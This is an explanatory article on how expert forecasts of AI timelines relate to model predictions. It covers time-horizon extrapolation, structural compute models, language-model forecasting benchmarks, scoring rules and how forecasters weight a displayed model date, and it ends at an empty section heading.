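# Expert forecasts of AI timelines when forecasters are shown model predictions

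## What the forecaster is asked and what is shown

AI timeline forecasts are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing most office work as well as a skilled professional. Researchers collect them from surveys, expert panels and prediction markets. Mathematical models and trend lines now produce dates as well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research institute RAND, that the most influential of these models shape expectations in research, industry and government. An expert who answers a timeline question may therefore have seen a computed date. Hybrid forecasting is any procedure that combines human and machine forecasts, either by the forecaster's judgment or by a formula.

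The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one such question, put to a standing panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. For this question, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert answered 2050.

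Suppose a panelist has 2050 in mind, sees "model median: 2035" beside the answer box, and types 2044. (The display and its date are hypothetical; the institute mentions no such display.) Moving was sensible if the model draws on data she had not weighed properly, but she may have moved only because a number was there. Her answer alone doesn't show which happened.

### The forecast as a distribution

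A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined capability, since a single year leaves out most of what the panelist believes. It is usually written as a cumulative function F(t), the probability that the capability has arrived by the end of year t. F cannot fall as t grows. The median is the year in which F reaches 0.5, and the 80% range runs from the year in which F reaches 0.1 to the year in which it reaches 0.9.

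A panelist with F(2033) = 0.1, F(2050) = 0.5 and F(2090) = 0.9 has a median of 2050 and an 80% range of 57 years. A colleague with the same median might have an 80% range from 2045 to 2056. A form that collects only the median records the same answer from both, even though their forecasts differ a great deal.

The panel's published figures need some care for the same reason. The median expert put 25% on a date by 2039 and 75% on a date by 2065. Those are quartiles, so the interval between them holds half the probability, not 80% of it. They also depend on the condition that agreement comes before 2100 at all, to which the median expert gave 80%. If one person held all these views (medians taken across a panel need not fit together so neatly), multiplication would remove the condition:

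- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60
- by 2100: 0.80

Straight-line interpolation then puts the unconditional median at about 2057, seven years later than the 2050 on the form. The 90% point, which is the upper end of the 80% range, falls somewhere after 2100. A model's unconditional median of 2050 is therefore an earlier forecast than a panelist's answer of 2050 on this form, though the two numbers would look the same on a screen.

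### What counts as model output

Model output is a number or distribution from one of three sources. A trend extrapolation continues a measured series into the future. A structural timeline model calculates a date from equations that link quantities such as computing power, research effort and the automation of research. A language model forecast is the probability or date that a large language model returns when prompted with the question.

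The most frequently used trend is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the AI model's successes and failures. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an example of a forecast based on this trend. The best model then had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and past doubling times implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author started from that extrapolation and adjusted it by judgment, raising the median guess to 24 hours because recent doublings looked possibly faster.

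The AI Futures Model is a prominent structural model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it originally used the time horizon to set how much effective computing power an "Automated Coder" would need. They have since added two alternatives to the time horizon, which are the speedup that AI gives to software engineers and AI company revenue. Language model forecasts are the newest of the three kinds. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) collected 862 forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the results of 21 recent papers and found a median absolute error of 0.053 standard deviations.

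Other people's forecasts differ from model predictions, even when both are shown as numbers on the same screen. Sarma and colleagues also treat expert surveys and crowd platforms separately from computing-based models and trend extrapolation. A panel median or market price combines human judgments, some of which may already rely on the model being shown, so a forecaster who consults both may count the same evidence twice.

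A person's forecast can be hard to separate from a model's prediction when the forecaster helped build the model, as Daniel Kokotajlo did with the AI Futures Model. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median is still a person's forecast, so a display that labeled it "the model" would be inaccurate.

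### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen, and about 80% of her 80% ranges contain the true date. Checking this takes many resolved questions. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful, because someone who answers every question with the long-run base rate can be perfectly calibrated without showing which events are more likely than others.

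The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 0.30:

If the event happens: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
If it does not: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

Studies average the squared error over questions, and some multiply the result by 100. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) does this, so an uninformative forecast of 0.5 scores 25.

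Squaring the error gives the forecaster a reason to state the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q but states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. She therefore expects a worse score if she moves her stated forecast towards a displayed number that has not changed her mind.

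A timeline forecast can be split into a series of such yes-or-no questions, one for each year, about whether the capability will have arrived by 2030, by 2031, and so on. Adding the scores for all the years gives a single score for the whole distribution, called the ranked probability score.

### Three meanings of "improves"

For example, an expert's unaided forecast on one of those yearly questions, made before she sees any model output, is 0.30. The model's forecast is 0.80, and after seeing it she revises her forecast to 0.50.

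| Forecast | Probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided expert | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Model alone | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Plain average of the two | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Aided expert | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the event happens, the aided expert's forecast will have been much more accurate than her unaided one, much less accurate than the model's, and slightly less accurate than the average. Whether the display "improved" her forecast therefore depends on which of the three it is compared with, and each comparison is relevant to a different practical question.

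An organization that will ask experts anyway can decide whether to show them the model by comparing aided with unaided forecasts. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks* compares 12 three-person teams that worked without AI with 14 that had access to a language model. The aided forecasts could be better even if the humans added nothing, since people who copied a better model would also improve. Only a comparison with the model alone can show whether experts are worth consulting once the model exists.

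The plain average is harder to beat than it looks. For any two forecasts a and b, the Brier score of their average equals the mean of their two scores minus (a − b)²/4. In the table, that reduction is 0.0625 whichever way the question resolves. Anyone with an unaided forecast and a model output can get it by averaging the two, without discussion or showing the expert the model's output. An expert who sees the output and then scores worse than the average over many questions has spent time producing a worse combination. She can also do better than the average if she knows when to trust the model, which is the main argument for having a person combine the forecasts.

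A single question cannot settle any of this. If the event in the table does not happen, the ranking reverses, with the unaided expert first and the model last. Comparing procedures requires at least dozens of resolved questions, and there are not that many on AI timelines.

### Why timelines are harder than the questions used in trials

Most hybrid methods were developed on questions that resolve soon. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition asked, among other things, whether people could improve their forecasts of geopolitical events if they had access to statistical models' predictions. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reanalyzes part of the competition's data, 1,055 forecasts on 52 questions by 111 people who had not seen model predictions. It excludes forecasts from the last seven days before an answer was due, because too little uncertainty might remain by then. A forecaster who predicts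 AGI in 2050 has the opposite problem of too much uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, point out that nobody has a track record on AGI because it has not arrived, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not transfer.

Early years provide only weak feedback. Suppose one forecaster gave a 3% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gave 10%. If 2030 passes without AGI, their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.01. This difference is tiny, and it favors the first forecaster even if 10% was the more reasonable forecast.

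Shorter-range questions about AI give faster feedback. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but argues that someone can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and still hold long timelines. An error in a one-year benchmark forecast therefore does not show how much to correct a forecast of a date decades away.

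Forecast dates also depend on which milestone the question defines and how it is framed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. They report that a change of framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. In the 2026 panel question, the main definition compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote on the same page uses "top human performance" instead. If the model's date refers to one of these definitions and the expert's to the other, part of the difference between their dates is not disagreement.

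Progress in chess was easier to forecast than progress toward high-level machine intelligence because chess had one accepted rating scale and a known human score on it. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1965 onwards and correctly extrapolated that a program would pass the best human level in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no metric of progress for high-level machine intelligence. Six years later there are far more measurements, but how they relate to the capability being forecast is still disputed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

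Partly for that reason, different models give different dates, and the same model can give different dates when its parameters change. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with eight parameters as an alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33. Its author objects that one parameter of the larger model, which governs whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could shift the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Forecasts can also change within months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance to a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that it would likely arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and warned that they had published in haste and might have made modeling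 errors. An expert who consults such a source has to decide which version to use and how far to trust it.

### How much direct evidence there is

As of December 2026, a limited search of preprints and the web found no randomized trial that showed model output to AI experts and then scored their timeline forecasts, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist. Evidence on how seeing a number affects people's forecasts comes mostly from geopolitics and business, where outcomes arrive quickly and definitions are stable. Forecasters of AI timelines have very little data to work with, and *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of work on combining human and machine forecasts, concludes that such combinations often improve accuracy but that machines do worse than people in uncertain or data-sparse domains.

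The closest studies on AI do not test how seeing model predictions affects experts' timeline forecasts. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the effects of AI conditional on hypothetical evaluation results. Those results were scenarios to reason from, not anyone's forecast of a date.

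*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) is closer to this topic. People and GPT-4o received the same evidence about 100 AI-related advances and predicted, among other things, their timing. People predicted the dates better, scoring 0.65 to GPT-4o's 0.54. But they never saw the model's answers, and many of the events had already happened, so the study relied on participants to skip any they recognized. The result is also a poor guide to how today's experts would compare with today's models, because GPT-4o is old and Vivalt, citing the Forecasting Research Institute, writes that AI has been doing better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events.

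## The model numbers and how far they can be trusted

How much a model's predicted date should change an expert's forecast depends on what went into the prediction and whether similar predictions have been right before. Trend extrapolations are the easiest to check because the whole calculation fits on one line.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

If the time horizon doubles every D days, a horizon of H₀ grows to H₀ × 2^(t/D) after t days. Setting this equal to a target horizon H and solving for t gives

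date = today + D × log₂(H / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, and D converts them into days.

METR measures the current horizon, H₀, by testing AI models on a set of tasks. For most of the tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The AI model attempts each task six times. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A natural target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, which is 3.38 doublings from 16 hours.

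The doubling time is less settled because it depends on where the fitted trend starts. METR (2026) put it at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The full series since 2019 gives about 196 days, close to the seven months in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the metric. The table below uses less rounded values. Its first row starts from 8.5 hours and its last from 55 hours, the ends of the uncertainty interval around the 16-hour estimate.

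| Current horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Days if D = 88.6 | Days if D = 130.8 | Days if D = 196.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.30 | 381 | 562 | 844 |
| 16 hours | 3.38 | 300 | 443 | 665 |
| 55 hours | 1.60 | 142 | 210 | 315 |

The middle row gives March 2027, July 2027 and March 2028 when counted from 8 May 2026, the day METR posted the measurement. The earliest date from the table is September 2026, which has already passed, and the latest is August 2028.

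"Today" in the formula should be roughly the date the measured model came out. Someone who uses the current date instead, and repeats the calculation in December 2026 with the same 16 hours, will get dates seven months later only because the measurement is older.

The date is much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the current horizon. If the true current horizon is half the estimate, the date slips by one doubling time, whereas a doubling time twice as long as estimated doubles the whole wait. Changing the target also has little effect. A work year of 2,000 hours is only 3.6 doublings beyond a work month, and the horizon reaches it by early 2030 even at the slowest of the three rates.

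This makes it hard to close the gap between the trend and the AI experts' median of 2050 for AGI by adjusting the inputs. At a doubling time of 196.5 days, a trend starting from 16 hours in May 2026 would pass 400 trillion hours by mid-2050. An expert who sees the extrapolation and still answers 2050 must think that the trend will slow drastically, or that success on long benchmark tasks is not the capability they were asked to forecast. Either view could be reasonable, but a year halfway between the two dates would not represent either very well.

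### Where the extrapolation breaks

The extrapolation starts from the best models, whose current horizons are the hardest to measure. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper bound on its ability. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months at 131 days per doubling. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used.

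METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and conclude that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anyone making the calculation now should take H₀ from the newer measurements, not the May ones.

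New tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR moved to its current task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the fitted line steeper. With the current horizon held at 16 hours, the shorter doubling time alone would bring forward the date when the horizon reaches one work-month by almost four months.

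Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through most of that easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1 in December 2024, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes. A trend fitted over those years may overstate how fast horizons grow on longer tasks, where difficulty rises faster. The relation is close to linear outside the 2-to-30-minute range,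 which gives some support to extrapolating from recent models alone, but their horizon estimates are the noisiest.

The constant doubling time is an assumption about the future, which METR supports by its fit to past data. An exponential curve matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also considers a logistic curve, which would level off, but calls it a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It notes that small differences in early data would give such a curve very different ceilings. The data are therefore weak evidence about when growth might level off.

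Growth could also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated inside Anthropic and found that the company's benchmark index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As of October 2026, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that part of Anthropic's faster pace came from catching up with the frontier, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The cause matters for a long extrapolation because budgets cannot grow faster than the economy forever, whereas research that AI speeds up might keep accelerating for some time.

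The largest doubts concern what the horizon measures. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks rarely punish mistakes, seldom limit resources and never require working with other agents, and that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since METR found similar exponential trends in other domains. But the horizons in those domains were at different levels, and the calculation depends partly on the level.

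The November update gives some idea of what the older suite left out. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are close to what an AI would have to do to take over research, and they are also the hardest to score automatically.

Naam estimates the gap between benchmark and workplace performance. Among tasks that staff actually gave to AI, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on those about 9 minutes long in Google's data and 16 minutes long in OpenAI's, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If the gap stayed constant, models would need another five to five and a half doublings to reach the same length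 on real tasks, which would take slightly less than two years at 131 days per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the doubling time is longer for real tasks and the delay is greater for more distant targets.

His comparison uses task lengths that were not measured in the same way. METR's testers come to a task without background, and someone who knows the project may finish it up to ten times faster. The companies' figures also depend on which tasks employees chose to hand over. I doubt the multiples of 33 and 41 would hold if the tasks were carefully matched, but even a much smaller gap would move the date by several doubling times.

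The choice of success rate has a similar effect. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours, a quarter of the 50% figure, so requiring 80% reliability adds two doublings, or about 260 days at the middle rate. These uncertainties are tolerable when forecasting the same benchmark over the next year or two, and the trend is a sensible starting point. Forecasting AGI also requires a target horizon, which no measurement provides.

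### Biological anchors and the Direct Approach

Structural models are meant to derive the target. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. It bases the estimate on biological quantities, or anchors, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or the computation evolution took to produce the human brain. These quantities differ by many orders of magnitude, so the estimate is a wide probability distribution.

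The rest of the model projects how much computation developers will be able to afford. In simplified form:

E(t) = spending on one training run × computation per dollar × gain from better algorithms
F(t) = probability that the requirement is no greater than E(t)

As spending grows and hardware and algorithms improve, E(t) exceeds more of the possible requirements, so F(t) rises. F(t) is the probability that the necessary computation is attainable, which differs slightly from the probability that transformative AI has arrived. Cotra expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when data or testing might delay it, and to understate that chance in the long term, when someone might have found a different route. She was inclined to use the model as a rough guide for 10 to 50 years ahead.

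This model can be compared with people's own forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, with incentives for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) used the superforecasters' median answers in the model where they matched its inputs, and kept Cotra's distribution for the computation required. The tournament's direct question about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists.

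| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors with Cotra's 2020 inputs | about 8% | about 46% | about 78% |
| Biological anchors with superforecasters' inputs | about 3% | about 20% | 61% |
| Superforecasters' direct answers on AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

A survey after the tournament undermines the apparent match between the second and third rows. In the survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.8% chance of transformative AI, while the model with their inputs gave about 35% for the same year. Different definitions explain some of the gap, since the survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%. The survey also had no incentives for accuracy.

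The superforecasters' answers were also hard to reconcile. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, by the end of 2072. Some teams cited Cotra's report in their reasoning, so the forecasts were not all independent of it.

All of these numbers are now out of date. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Cotra had already moved her own median from 2050 to 2040. The numbers still show how much a model's predicted date can change when someone else supplies the inputs.

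The Direct Approach, which the research organization Epoch released in May 2023, shows this more clearly. It resembles biological anchors but estimates the required computation from scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the computation used to train it. Hadshar ran it with three sets of inputs.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
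| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91.4% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Algorithmic progress, powers of ten per year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Direct survey answer for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The ranges are not fully comparable, since Epoch's are 80% intervals and the tournament's come from 5th and 95th percentile answers. Hadshar also gives Epoch's range for algorithmic progress as 0.35–0.75 elsewhere. Even so, growth in spending clearly contributed most to the 29-year gap between 2036 and 2065, followed closely by algorithmic progress. Over ten years, the budget would grow by a factor of 19 to 660 under Epoch's range for spending growth, and by a factor of 2 or 3 under the superforecasters' range.

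An expert who sees only the model's date, 2036, beside the answer box cannot tell whether she disagrees with its assumptions about budgets. If she also sees the inputs, she can change the ones she knows something about and see the new date. The defaults extrapolate past trends, and Epoch did not present the default output as its staff's overall view.

Putting a forecaster's own inputs into a model does not make its output her forecast. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gave 53% for 2070, but when asked directly, they gave less than 4%. Some of them presumably doubted that computation alone would be sufficient, and changing the spending figure cannot express that doubt. Forecasters can check the inputs within a year or two, and a model whose spending or efficiency projections have already proved wrong deserves less weight.

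### Language models and the ForecastBench dispute

Language models do have a large scored record of forecasts. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems about 500 questions in each round and scores their forecasts as the outcomes become known. Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as stock prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

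In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considered significant because these questions often require judgment about one-off events.

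The test behind this claim started from the assumption that the AI and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the leading xAI and Google DeepMind entries. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but that does not prove the AI and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute says that the intervals overlap substantially and fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

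*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis posted on a forum, gives intervals for the market questions. It subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due from the forecaster's Brier score, so a negative difference means the forecaster did better than the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173 (interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi's difference was −0.0220 (−0.0403 to −0.0055). The gap between Cassi and the superforecasters is small compared with the uncertainty in either difference.

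Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison were two years old. Thirty-nine superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024, working largely alone, while the AI systems kept improving. The superforecasters also answered different questions from the newer systems, so the two can only be compared indirectly, using market prices. Good Judgment argues that superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and that teams do better than individuals.

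The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the criticism is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Dominus checked part of the problem by reweighting the human questions to match the wider pool. The superforecasters' score barely changed, from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so an unlucky mix of questions does not seem to explain the result. The reweighting does not measure how a team of superforecasters would do today.

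Good Judgment's other objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus measured how much seeing the price improves scores on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

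Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the displayed market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without that correction, only Cassi and the superforecasters' median did significantly better. The superforecasters, like the models, had seen the prices. Dominus also cautions that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, because a forecaster can reach a similar number independently.

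Good Judgment describes a separate test by the Financial Times, in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's written reasoning relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters had done better than the market, for example by holding their forecast of a September 2025 cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The test covered only one recurring type of decision, which is too narrow to support a general conclusion, but it illustrates how a system can be accurate and still add little to a public market price.

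The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but searches in December found no results from it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), from Metaculus, is the closest thing to a new human baseline. It compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead was 20 points a year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the comparison depends heavily on which bot or team of bots is used.

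AI systems have also started winning open competitions. In September 2026, one became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to stringent head-to-head contests. Overall, the evidence supports rough parity on short-range questions for the best systems, but it doesn't justify treating any given chatbot as a superforecaster.

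### From short questions to AI dates

AGI questions lack the base rates and quick feedback behind these results. A language model that searches for information will probably find any crowd forecast or expert survey published online, so its predicted date could largely restate human forecasts that the expert already knows. A display of the prediction should therefore state whether the model had access to published timelines, and ideally show its answer without them.

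AI systems underestimate AI progress, as Todd found superforecasters do, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which followed conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. In the summer of 2026, for instance, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, that year.

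Forecasters disagree about how to interpret these misses. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so several years of surprises might amount to one large mistake that need not recur. In that case, a language model's AGI date needs no special correction. Another possibility is that the usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting slightly may work badly for AI, where reasoning from scaling laws has done better. If so, the model's date is probably too late. The record is too short to show which explanation is right.

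Asking the system to adopt another outlook does not seem to solve this. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that when someone prompts a forecasting AI to assume fast timelines, it raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what the assumption implies. They also thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Many useful timeline questions are conditional, such as when AGI will arrive if spending on training stops growing in 2028.

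## How forecasters combine a model's number with their own view

A forecaster who sees a model's date can ignore it, adopt it or settle somewhere in between. Psychologists who study how people use advice usually describe her answer as a weighted average:

final forecast = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × model output

A forecaster's final estimate can be written as a weighted average, with weight α on her own estimate and 1 − α on the model's. She ignores the model if α = 1 and copies it if α = 0. We can use this formula to describe how far she moved even if she never calculated an average. For example, she might have read the model's documentation, changed her mind about one assumption and arrived at a new date.

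### Measuring the weight

The simplest method is to ask for a forecast twice, before and after showing the model. Then

weight on the model = (final − initial) / (model − initial)

The panelist who first forecast 2050, saw the model's prediction of 2035 and revised her forecast to 2044 moved 6 of the 15 years toward the model. She therefore gave the model a weight of 0.4 and her own forecast a weight, α, of 0.6.

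The ratio is too sensitive to small revisions when the two estimates start close together. If she had started at 2036, moving one year in the model's direction would give a weight of 1, and moving two years would give a weight of 2. Moving away from the model gives a negative weight. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) follows the usual practice of setting weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0.

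Many forecasting platforms collect only one forecast from each person, made with the model's prediction on the screen. Researchers can then estimate the average weight forecasters give the model by comparing these forecasts with those of a control group that never saw it. Suppose the control group's average forecast is 2045, and the average among people shown a model date of 2032 is 2043.2. If people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups would have averaged about 2045 without the model. Seeing the model's date therefore moved the average forecast by 1.8 years of the 13-year gap between 2045 and 2032, a weight of about 0.14.

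This method cannot recover any one person's weight. Everyone might have moved slightly, or one person in seven might have copied the model's answer while the rest ignored it. The spread of the answers helps tell these cases apart. If everyone used the same α, the variance among people who saw the model would be α² times the variance in the control group, or 74% of it when α is 0.86. If one in seven had copied the model's answer, the variance could be larger than in the control group, because the copied answers would all be 2032.

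### Averaging dates or waiting times

The same weight can produce different dates, depending on what the forecaster averages. Take an expert whose own median is 2045 and a model whose median is 2032. Counted from the end of 2026, these are waits of 19 and 6 years. At a model weight of 0.14:

calendar years: 0.86 × 2045 + 0.14 × 2032 = 2043.2
logarithm of years from now: 19^0.86 × 6^0.14 = 16.2 years, or 2042.2

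| Weight on the model | Averaging calendar years | Averaging the logarithm of years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2043.2 | 2042.2 |
| 0.5 | 2038.5 | 2036.7 |

The logarithmic average gives an earlier date than the average in calendar years, unless the expert and the model agree or one of them gets all the weight. On a logarithmic scale, going from 6 to 12 years is the same size of change as going from 19 to 38, because both double the wait. Logarithmic averaging therefore suits errors that grow with the length of the wait, such as an error in the doubling time of a trend. Averaging in calendar years is better for errors of a fixed size, such as a six-month delay to a product launch.

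The choice of scale also affects the weight that a researcher calculates afterwards. If the expert moves her forecast from 2045 to 2040, her weight on the model is 0.38 in calendar years and 0.26 on a logarithmic scale. A study that reports a weight for timeline forecasts has to state which scale it used.

Neither method gives a full distribution. To get one, the expert can take a weighted average of her probability and the model's for each year. If she gives a 15% chance of arrival by 2032 and the model gives 50%, the result is about 20% when the model's weight is 0.14 and 32.5% when it is 0.5.

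### What forecasters did with a statistical model

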